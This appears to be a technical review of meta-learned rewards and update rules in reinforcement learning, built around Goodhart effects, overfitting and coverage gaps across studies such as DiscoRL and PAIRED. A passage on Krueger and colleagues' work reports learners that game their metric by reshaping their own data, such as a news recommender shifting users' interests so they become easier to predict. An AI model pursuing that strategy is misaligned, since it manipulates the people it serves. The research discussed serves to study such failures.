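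In an example from the 2010 paper, a bird looks for worms that appear at random at the ends of three corridors, and it can see a worm only when it gets there. It plans its route with a model built on the false assumption that what it sees now is all it needs to know. Rewarded only for eating, it keeps expecting food where it once found some, gets stuck, and eats about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moves at random eats about 60. With the best reward function that Singh and colleagues found, which mostly rewards actions the bird hasn't taken recently, it eats about 409. This reward function keeps the bird moving but doesn't correct its model.

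Sorg then varied the limitation by changing how far ahead the bird planned. In this version the bird could see the worm, but reaching it sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. Rewarding unfamiliar actions improved results for birds that planned fewer than eight steps ahead. For birds that planned eight or more, no other reward did better than rewarding worms alone. The best reward for a weak planner is therefore not necessarily a good one for a stronger planner.

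The best reward found by search can reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1.0. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Agents needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which are too short for learning to fish to be worthwhile, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, it did the opposite.

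A designer who searched with lifetimes of 25,000 steps and then let agents live for 50,000 would be using a reward that punishes what the designer wants most, even though the grid, the fish and the designer's values hadn't changed. The switch also came later for agents that acted at random more often, because they kept eating the bait on the way to the fish. Searching over more grids wouldn't prevent this failure if every agent in the search had the same short lifetime, because the coverage gap is in the learners rather than the environments.

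Much of the advantage of a searched reward over plain fitness comes from fitting the reward to a learner's weaknesses. A search that removed everything specific to the learner would also remove much of this benefit, which complicates the case that diverse meta-training removes Goodhart effects. Different learners would have to share weaknesses, such as exploring too little, for a reward to keep the benefit without being specific to one of them.

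In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched for Hungry-Thirsty rewards with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps the best. The programs could calculate any number from the agent's hunger and thirst, and the best one beat the winner from 2009, which had to come from a coarse grid of values. The results also offer some encouragement about overfitting to the environments. The search found a slightly better reward, after lagging for about ten generations, when the agent's position was added as an input, even though this gave it an obvious way to overfit. Adding up to four random numbers as inputs slowed the search relatively little.

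People who think diverse meta-training removes Goodhart effects would expect this, since random numbers can't help consistently across many environments. An input that predicts success in every training environment is much harder to reject. In Hungry-Thirsty, the walls never move and food is always in a corner, so a reward that uses position could do well in all 12 layouts but badly in an environment with a different floor plan.

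### Testing the same rewards on other learners

Most designers find rewards by hand. They try one, watch what the agent learns, adjust the numbers and try again. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked self-driving car researchers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight groups that described their process had worked this way. Knox and colleagues worried that such rewards would suit only the algorithm and the amount of training used while adjusting them. They also found that seven of the nine reward functions they could check scored a drive that crashed halfway higher than staying parked.

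Booth, Knox and colleagues tested the worry about overfitting in Hungry-Thirsty in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They call a reward overfit to a set of learners if some other reward does worse with those learners but better across a wider range of learners. They shortened each run to 200 steps, after which the agent started again, and trained agents on 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by how long agents went without hunger, then changed one setting of the Q-learning agent and ranked the same rewards again.

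Booth and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of reward functions before and after a change in the learning rate or discount factor. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11, and changing the discount factor gave between 0.04 and 0.12. At a correlation of 0.11, a reward function that beats another under the old setting has about a 55% chance of beating it under the new one.

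One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in the other three states. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger in 400,000 steps of training. With the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.8, they averaged between 87,000 and 102,000.

Some of the discount factor's effect may come from changing which behavior is best, rather than from overfitting in the usual sense. At a discount factor of 0.5, a meal five steps away is worth only 1/32 of a meal now, so a different behavior can be best under the same reward. Changing the learning rate doesn't alter the best behavior, but the correlation was just as low in that case.

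Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take longer to train, so the researchers used 107 rewards written by human experts. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, although most of these estimates are imprecise because there were so few rewards. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, had a correlation of 0.25. They were also the only pair with the same best reward, which was plain fitness.

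The reward with the largest difference between the two algorithms scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers ran this comparison 30 more times, the average difference was about half as large. The drop is an example of regressional Goodhart in the experiment itself, because they had chosen the reward for its large difference in a small number of runs. The remaining difference was large and statistically significant.

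This is the clearest evidence that a reward can overfit its learner, but it comes from a single small world. It also doesn't rule out a reward that works reasonably well for all the algorithms. Nobody in this experiment searched for the reward with the best average across algorithms, as an outer loop with varied learners would. Such a search might well succeed, but the designer would have to choose which algorithms to include and how to weight them.

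### What experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to produce the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and those who made the ten best agents earned a bonus. Fitness alone would have worked as the reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added something to it.

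Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The test was fairly lenient, since a reward counted as overfit if any earlier attempt by the same person clearly beat it with any one of three standard algorithms. With about four attempts per person, some final choices would fail this test by chance. Still, one participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

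Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward that described the wrong task. The table compares two of these rewards with plain fitness and the 2009 winner.

| Reward | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fitness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winner of the 2009 search | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
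| Expert B | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Both experts' reward functions give the agent positive reward for being hungry as long as it isn't thirsty. It can collect this reward at nearly every step by standing at the water and drinking. Under Expert B's reward function, this is the best behavior. Under Expert A's, the agent does best by going to eat if the food is close, but by staying at the water if the food is far away, because it would probably get thirsty on the way. In the larger of the study's two grids, the longest trip takes 16 steps, and the agent can still eat when it arrives only about a fifth of the time.

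83% of participants submitted a reward that worked when food and water were as close together as possible, in neighboring corners, but only 47% submitted one that also worked when the two were as far apart as possible. Most participants had ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, without considering how those numbers add up over time.

The software chose a new layout every time a participant trained an agent. A third of the layouts are hard, with food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained four agents had about an 80% chance of seeing at least one. Many participants probably saw a hard layout but may have tested their final reward only in easy ones. An automated search that tests every candidate in all 12 layouts would avoid this mistake, so the removal view is right in this case and the search has an advantage over the experts.

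Designers increasingly leave this trial and error to language models, which write and revise the reward as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 choices that designers of such systems make, such as how many earlier attempts to show the model. Only four clearly helped across the tasks and methods tested, and most of the rest had small or uncertain effects. But a recipe tuned on four tasks also did well on other tasks. Some lessons from a small set of environments do carry over, although it seems hard to predict by intuition which ones will.

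### Choosing environments that expose flaws

When there are too many environments to test them all, a designer has to decide which to look at next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that makes this choice. It uses a simulated car that must merge into the left lane. The car's reward is a weighted sum of six features, including its speed and distance from other cars, and the designer sets the weights.

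The method treats the designer's weights as evidence about what the designer wants. Write w̃ for the weights the designer has given and w* for the true ones. The method assumes that designers who have looked at a set of environments 𝓜 choose their weights with probability

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\mathcal M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big[\beta\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}R_{w^{*}}\big(\xi_{\tilde w,M}\big)\Big].$$

Here ξ is the route the car takes in environment M when it follows the designer's weights, R scores that route by the true weights, and β is larger for more reliable designers. Under this formula, designers tend to pick weights that produce good driving in the environments they have seen. The formula doesn't cover driving in other environments, so many different true weights remain possible.

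The method then estimates how much the designer's response to each environment in a new batch would narrow down the plausible rewards, and proposes the most informative environment. The car drives there under the current reward, the designer sees what happens and revises the weights, and the process repeats. The most informative environments are often ones where plausible rewards lead to different driving, so the method tends to find failures and high regret even though it doesn't look for them directly.

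He and Dragan compared this with choosing environments at random and with choosing "difficult" ones, where cars and obstacles were closest. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret in held-out environments than either alternative. In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, it led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. In one case, the current reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars, an environment that a designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped.

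This solves one problem with averages, which can hide a failure in a single separating environment. Here, one such environment can be enough to expose the failure, if the method proposes it and the designer notices.

The environments that He and Dragan's method proposes come from batches drawn uniformly from a development set, and they say that the method works best if this set includes every scenario the car will meet in use. In their experiments, the environments differed in where the cars and obstacles started, and all the other cars drove at a constant speed, so no selection from such a set will show how a reward handles a driver who brakes suddenly. They list obtaining realistic distributions of environments as an open problem.

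The method also assumes that some set of weights produces the right behavior in every environment. Designers can add features, and the method can then re-evaluate their earlier answers. Until they do, none of the rewards it considers can depend on a missing feature. For example, none of the six features describes the road surface, so the method has no basis for proposing an icy road.

Finally, someone has to recognise bad behavior to protect the process from a faulty fitness score, and they can do this only if the fault is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether they had completed their tasks. On simple jobs such as pressing a button, the correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78. On tasks where a robot assists a patient, it was only 0.36, partly because success depends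 on forces that are hard to see. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

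## Update rules learned from populations of agents

In Hungry-Thirsty, the search changed only the reward, and the agents still learned by Q-learning, which people had designed. Three later projects learned part or all of the update rule instead. Each trained a single rule on a population of agents in different environments, and the number of environments grew from up to four in 2019 to 15 in 2020 and as many as 103 in 2025.

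### One loss function shared by twenty agents

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) describes MetaGenRL, a method that learns a loss function for control problems such as making a simulated robot run. The loss was learned from a population of 20 agents, each with its own environment, policy and critic (a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action). A standard hand-written rule trains the critics, while the learned loss L, with parameters α, is shared by all 20 agents and trains their policies.

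A small neural network with a memory computes the loss. It processes a recorded episode backwards, so when it reaches an action, it has already processed what happened afterwards. At each step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and the critic's estimates of future reward. It outputs one number per step, and the loss is the sum of these numbers.

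To improve the loss, each agent first changes its policy parameters φ in the direction that lowers L. The critic then estimates how good the changed policy's actions are, and the computer works out how a small change in α would have raised that estimate:

$$\nabla_{\alpha}\,Q_{\theta}\big(s,\pi_{\phi'}(s)\big),\qquad \phi'=\phi-\nabla_{\phi}L_{\alpha}.$$

This quantity is a meta-gradient, a slope calculated through a learning step. The outer loop adds up the meta-gradients from all the agents and adjusts α. If a change to α would help in one environment and do equal harm in another, the two contributions cancel. This cancellation is supposed to remove environment-specific tricks from the shared loss.

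Fitness in this scheme is the critic's estimate of the policy's value after one update, a proxy for the agent's eventual score. When Kirsch and colleagues used three updates instead, the results became slightly more variable, and with five they got worse.

The table compares the average scores of new agents trained with MetaGenRL and two earlier methods. An asterisk marks scores from environments that were absent from meta-training. Evolved Policy Gradients also learns a loss, but it does so by evolution, so it has to train agents from scratch to judge each version of the loss. RL² trains one network that acts as both the policy and the learning rule. Cheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that have to move forward, and in Lunar Lander the agent lands a spacecraft.

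| Method | Meta-training environments | Cheetah | Hopper | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | Cheetah, Hopper | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18* |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | Cheetah, Hopper | −571 | 20 | −540* |
| RL² | Cheetah, Hopper | 5,180 | 289 | −479* |
| MetaGenRL | Lunar Lander, Cheetah | 2,552 | 2,363* | 258 |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | Lunar Lander, Cheetah | −701 | 8* | −707 |
| RL² | Lunar Lander, Cheetah | 2,218 | 5* | 283 |
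| MetaGenRL | Cheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 2,541 | 2,345 | −148* |
| MetaGenRL | Cheetah, Lunar Lander, Walker, Ant | 3,331 | 2,452* | −71 |
| PPO (hand-designed) | none | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG (hand-designed) | none | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

RL² is a clear case of meta-overfitting. It matched the best hand-designed algorithm on Lunar Lander, one of its two training environments, but failed completely on Hopper, which it had not trained on. MetaGenRL, trained on the same two environments, scored 2,363 on Hopper, better than PPO. Kirsch and colleagues attribute MetaGenRL's better generalisation to the separation between rule and policy. Its loss has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 in each agent's policy and critic, and can affect behaviour only through training.

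The comparison with Evolved Policy Gradients is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because that method had no good rule to transfer. It did about as badly in its training environments as in new ones, even with a billion steps of experience, more than 80 times what MetaGenRL used.

The results with four training environments are some evidence against the view that diversity removes Goodhart effects. Kirsch and colleagues doubled the population to 40 when they added Walker and Ant, so each environment still had ten agents. The score on Lunar Lander fell from 18 to −148 when it was unseen, and from 258 to −71 when it was in the training set, although training on another set of four that included it gave 201. The score on unseen Hopper improved slightly.

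A likely reason is that Walker and Ant are two more robots that learn to move forward. Adding them made the set larger but cut Lunar Lander's share from a half to a quarter. The results are averages over few runs, and some agents on Lunar Lander got stuck for long periods, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, we would expect this pattern when extra environments come from the wrong part of the distribution.

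### From toy worlds to Atari

MetaGenRL depends heavily on its hand-designed critic. When Kirsch and colleagues withheld the critic's estimates from the loss, new agents made no meaningful progress. In 2020, Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient to see whether a search could find a substitute for the critic.

Under this rule, each agent outputs a policy and also a vector y of 30 numbers. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. The update rule receives the reward at each step, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It works backwards through 20 steps and outputs two things: a number π̂ for each action taken, and a target ŷ for the vector. The agent's parameters then change according to

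$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat\pi\;-\;\alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big].$$

A positive π̂ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves y towards its target. D_KL measures the distance between the two, and α_y sets the weight of this term. At first y is meaningless, and it becomes useful only if the search finds targets that make it carry information later updates can use.

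The search found such targets. Oh and colleagues could recover an agent's expected future reward from y after training, almost as accurately as from a standard value estimate. They could also recover the reward expected over shorter horizons, which a single standard estimate doesn't contain.

The rule never receives what the agent sees or which action it chose, so it has no direct way to learn that exits are usually in the top right corner, even if every training maze has one there. Oh and colleagues also cleared the rule's memory at the end of each episode. In early tests, this improved transfer because it made environment-specific patterns harder to exploit. As in Hungry-Thirsty, some of the protection comes from the designer leaving information out of the rule's inputs.

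The training used 960 agents at once. Each made five updates under the current rule, and the outer loop then adjusted the rule so that those updates would have led to more reward. The same agents then continued from where they were. Each agent's lifetime was between one and 30 million steps, depending on the environment, and when it ended, a new agent replaced it in a freshly drawn environment. Without replacements, all the agents would soon be experienced, and the search would stop selecting for rules that work for new agents. Including agents at different stages of training closes a coverage gap among learners, like the one in Sorg's fishing example, where the best reward depended on how long the agents lived.

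The five-update window creates a different problem. An agent with a lifetime of three million steps makes about 2,300 updates, and the outer-loop formula is based on the agent's performance after the last one. In practice, the search leaves out any effect an update has after its window. Goldie and colleagues note that this truncation biases the result. The bias is present in every environment, so it behaves like a measurement gap, and adding environments won't correct it.

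The variety of environments also made the search for a rule harder. If a learning rate is too high for one environment and too low for another, the search gets contradictory signals to make the rule's updates both smaller and larger. Oh and colleagues therefore chose each agent's learning rate to suit its environment, using results from earlier lifetimes. Someone who applies the finished rule to a new environment has to choose the learning rate by hand, so the rule's generality depends partly on a person's tuning.

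The 15 training environments were of three simple kinds, with five versions of each. In the first kind, the agent collects objects in a grid whose layout stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. In the second, the objects move to random places in every episode. The third is a "delayed chain", where the agent makes up to 50 choices in a row and the first one determines the reward at the end. Some chains also give random rewards along the way or show the agent irrelevant information.

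Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train new agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents beat human players on 14. A more informative result comes from comparing training sets. Adding delayed chains to the grid worlds markedly improved the results on Atari. In the chains, as in many video games, a reward may come long after the action that earned it, although the two look nothing alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that a small, carefully designed set of environments might be enough if it captures the important difficulties.

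That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to close a coverage gap with little effort. It also means that the designer has to know which difficulties matter, and according to the relocation view, diverse training still requires that knowledge.

Atari was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had chosen the final rule and its settings by performance on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing. They also added a small hand-designed correction that slightly improved the Atari scores. Even so, the rule did worse overall on Atari than A2C, which it had beaten in most of its training environments. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues cite this remaining gap on unseen environments as their reason for studying the training distribution, and they later added adversarial selection of grid worlds.

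### DiscoRL

DeepMind's next attempt, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), replaced the toy worlds with full video games. The learned rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so its first updates are random.

Each agent outputs a policy π, a prediction vector y for the current state, and another vector z for each possible action. Neither vector has an assigned meaning. The agent also makes a few predictions that people defined, such as the value of each action. The meta-network takes a short stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings, and produces targets for π, y and z, which the equation marks with hats. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

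$$\mathcal L_\theta=\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}+\sum_{u\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat u,u_\theta)\Big].$$

The sum runs over the three outputs, and D measures the distance between each one and its target. The first term covers the predictions with human definitions. The meta-network is trained by the meta-gradient

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)\approx\mathbb E\big[(\nabla_\eta\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big].$$

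The right-hand factor is the effect of the agent's parameters θ on its reward. The left-hand factor is the effect that a small change in the rule η would have had on θ. Multiplying the two shows how to change the rule so that the agent ends up with more reward.

Computing the left-hand factor requires working back through a series of updates. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers keep this series short because the usual method stores the intermediate results of every update, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of updates. The paper's own method reorders the calculation and needs less than a tenth of the memory in some setups. DiscoRL used this method but still worked back through a window of updates rather than an agent's whole lifetime.

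DiscoRL also replaced its agents periodically. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives their lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. A population with several lifetimes contains agents both early and late in training at any moment, and the shared update rule has to work for both.

The first rule, Disco57, was learned on 57 Atari games. According to the blog post, it scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published rule designed by people. An interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. On the usual scale for these games, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

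This impressive result is evidence that the search worked, but it concerns new agents on the same 57 games. The evidence about transfer comes from other benchmarks. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game.

For the second rule, Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that Disco103 scored similarly to Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best published result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

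Widening the set evidently didn't make the rule much worse on Atari, as it would have if doing well in one kind of game required doing badly in another. In terms of the earlier example of objectives P and T, the search space seems to have included an option that was good in both kinds of environment. This is the best evidence in these projects that a wider set can close a coverage gap.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from variety. ProcGen and DMLab-30 had become training environments, so only better scores on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban would count as transfer. Disco103 also had 206 agents, compared with 128 for Disco57, and used nearly twice as much computing. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience.

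All of these benchmarks are also games with a fixed list of possible actions, so the evidence doesn't cover robots, which need continuous movements. Fitness was the game's own score in every case, and none of the three projects tested whether variety protects against a score that rewards the wrong thing.

### A familiar game with an unfamiliar learner

Gaspard tested the released Disco103 rule on six games with much smaller agents. The agents received a short list of numbers instead of images. For Atari, these numbers were the contents of the console's memory. Each agent trained for four million steps, far fewer than in the shortest lifetime in DiscoRL. For comparison, Gaspard trained other agents with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm.

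Disco103 did better than DQN on two of the six games. On Qbert it averaged 874 to DQN's 409. But on Breakout, one of the 103 environments it had trained on, it scored 1.55 to DQN's 9.18. A meta-network with random weights did almost as well as Disco103 there, scoring 1.42.

The rule had therefore been trained on the game but not with this kind of learner. Results also depended on the learner in the two earlier cases, Sorg's and that of Booth and colleagues, so this is a plausible explanation. The short training may also explain much of the result, since Disco103's score on Qbert more than doubled between 500,000 and four million steps. DeepMind found that the rule works well with agents much larger than those in its training, but it may work less well with smaller ones. Either way, a full description of what a rule was trained on has to include the agents as well as the environments.

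### Ready-made benchmarks and random games

A defender of DiscoRL could argue that choosing the environments took the designer little effort. The researchers used three popular existing benchmarks, and the rule worked on games outside them. If designers can choose the meta-distribution by adopting benchmarks that other researchers already use, moving Goodhart effects to that choice is a very good tradeoff.

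But other people had already selected the tasks. Companies made Atari games to sell to players, who would soon have given up on a game whose score had no connection with skill. Researchers then kept the games that made useful tests, and designed ProcGen and DMLab-30 to test learning agents. The resulting tasks are hard but learnable, and their scores mostly track progress. DiscoRL's team could skip the curation because others had spent decades doing it. In a field without such benchmarks, somebody would have to do that curation first.

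Gaspard's project, GREMLIN, comes close to testing what happens without that inheritance. It follows DiscoRL's procedure but replaces the video games with randomly generated ones. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and a neural network with random weights determines the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches a randomly generated strategy, and half on a random score for the state the agent reaches.

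Even here, Gaspard did a good deal of selection. Gaspard rejected strategies that chose the same action more than 75% of the time, then kept only games in which two conventional learners did clearly better than any constant action or simple repeating pattern. Gaspard chose 16 of the first 48 games that passed, half of them because learning gave the largest advantage in those games. A game with nothing to learn can't help train a learning rule, so some filter of this kind is hard to avoid.

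The resulting rule improved on the untrained meta-network in all 26 games tested. These were the 16 training games, four random games that passed the filter but were not used in training, and six games designed by people. On the four held-out random games, the rule covered 96% of the distance between random play and DQN, about as much as on the training games, so the sampling gap was small.

The rule did much worse on the six human-designed games. Its average scores closed 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained meta-network and DQN, and it never caught up with DQN. The random games gave a reward at every step and always lasted 128 steps. In the human-designed games, the agent's actions can end an episode, rewards can be rare, and there can be up to 18 actions. In Acrobot, for instance, the agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum, and gets no benefit until the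 arm reaches a certain height.

The contrast between 96% and 19–65% looks like a coverage gap, which a meta-test on more random games would not have revealed. Gaspard notes that too little training could also explain the shortfall. GREMLIN was trained only once, on about 225 million steps of experience, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best result. More training might narrow the difference, but the training GREMLIN had was already enough for new games of the same kind.

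### Different searches over the same environments

Transfer also depends on how the outer loop searches. Goldie and colleagues compared several methods while keeping the training environments the same. They trained on either a single simulated robot or MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, then tested the learned components on other robots and games.

They started with "black-box" learning, where evolution or meta-gradients adjust the weights of a neural network. They also tried distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first on artificial inputs, and a version that produces a short formula instead of a network. Finally, they had a language model propose new algorithms as code, starting from a good human design and using the results of earlier proposals.

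One of the learned components replaces part of the loss in PPO. The language model's versions were clearly the worst in the training environments and the best in new ones. They were also very similar to PPO, the starting point of the search. In another experiment, the learned component was an optimizer, which decides how far to move each parameter during training. The network found by evolution had overfitted to MinAtar. The language model's version transferred better and was nearly identical to Adam, the standard human-designed optimizer.

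The language model may be a better searcher because its algorithms stay close to PPO and Adam, which people have used and adjusted on a huge range of problems. An algorithm that resembles them keeps the benefit of that testing, so its effective training distribution includes everything people tried, which is far wider than MinAtar. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that the model searches better because it proposes sensible ideas. If it is right, the designer of a search might get more transfer from choosing a good starting point than from adding a few environments.

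The language model failed badly, however, with an optimizer that takes 20 inputs per parameter, and many of its proposals produced errors. It also needs a human design to start from, and Goldie and colleagues couldn't find a suitable one for Learned Policy Gradient, whose prediction vector has no equivalent in the literature. The researchers also tuned the settings for the language model's algorithms in each test environment, which gave those algorithms some information about the test.

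Distillation had smaller effects. Copying a learned rule into a network of the same size often improved transfer slightly. For Learned Policy Gradient trained on grid worlds, both a same-size copy and a smaller one had better average results on MinAtar than the original, but with wide margins of error. For some optimizers, the smaller copy was worse. Short formulas had no general advantage, and two failed completely outside their training environments.

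This counts against a simple version of the idea that small objectives are safe because they have no room to memorize environments. A small rule may also lack room for useful behaviour. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each component only once, so another run could change the rankings. But the finding that the same environments can yield rules that transfer very differently seems secure.

### When learners change their own data

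In many situations outside games, other people or programs react to the learner, whereas an Atari game stays the same however well the agent plays it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in cooperative tasks where the agent's partner was learning at the same time, which was unlike anything in Disco103's training.

In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The whole improvement had come from the partner's learning and the two agents' adjustment to each other. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored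 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. An update rule can evidently handle some situations that its meta-distribution left out, although a designer would have had trouble predicting which ones.

A more basic problem arises when learners can make their own future data easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service that predicts which articles people will click. The service can become more accurate by modelling its audience better or by changing the audience until it is easy to predict. Many ordinary training methods never lead to the second strategy, because they optimize only the current prediction. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop to training can bring it out.

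Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{cooperated last step}]-\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\text{cooperates now}]-\tfrac12 .$$

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and always defect. Cooperation here represents unwanted investment in changing the future.

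Agents trained in the ordinary way defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly ranks the learners by the same reward as before and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had been cooperating was more likely to start a step with the extra point, so it tended to score higher when the outer loop chose which agents to copy.

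Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that rotates the agents through copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates has moved to another copy by the next step, so the benefit goes to the agent that takes its place. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar test with predictions, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

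The researchers then built a crude simulation of a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty learners, each with its own copy of the user population, predicted clicks, and the outer loop selected them for accuracy. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted more quickly.

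Such a result doesn't fit neatly into the formula for the outer loop, which assumes that p(e) stays the same whatever the learners do, because here the learners help to determine it. Accuracy also can't distinguish better predictions from an audience that has become easier to predict. Drawing more news services from the same distribution would solve neither problem.

Rotation did not significantly affect how fast or how much users changed. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think rotation is unsuitable for this simulation because the 20 user populations start out identical and then diverge, so a learner that has adapted to one population moves to another that may need different recommendations. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy of the environment has the same best action, so moving does not hurt performance. Rotation therefore works best when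 the environments stay alike, which makes it hard to combine with a deliberately varied training set.

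## Adversarial choice of training environments

In most of the searches described so far, the designer chose the training environments and their weights before the search began. An adversarial curriculum keeps adjusting the weights to concentrate training on environments where the current learner does badly. In the general approach, called unsupervised environment design, the designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze. A second program, the teacher, sets the parameters, and each setting is called a level.

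Researchers developed this approach for training single agents, and most of what they know about its guarantees and failures comes from that setting. In 2023, the GROOVE project applied it to a learned update rule.

### Why the teacher maximizes regret

If the teacher looks for levels where the learner scores lowest, its surest strategy in a maze is to wall off the exit. Every learner then scores zero and learns nothing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) reports the same failure in a simulated hopping robot. The teacher could apply forces to the robot's joints, up to a limit that rose over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached its maximum, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

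Regret avoids this because it is zero in a maze without an exit, so the teacher gets no reward for building one. A level has high regret only if some policy would do well there and the current policy doesn't.

Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants, and an antagonist, which works with the teacher. Write U for an agent's total reward in level e. The estimate is

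$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U_e(\pi^A)-U_e(\pi^P).$$

The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the difference is largest in the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist scores highest there. The levels therefore start simple and get harder as the protagonist improves.

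Dennis and colleagues tested the resulting agents on human-designed mazes. In the two hardest, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a score-minimizing teacher reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks never did. Random placement rarely produces long corridors, so those agents had little practice with them.

### What the guarantee requires

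The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the protagonist ends up with a policy that minimizes the worst-case regret:

$$\pi^{P}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{e\in\Theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_e(\pi')-U_e(\pi)\Big].$$

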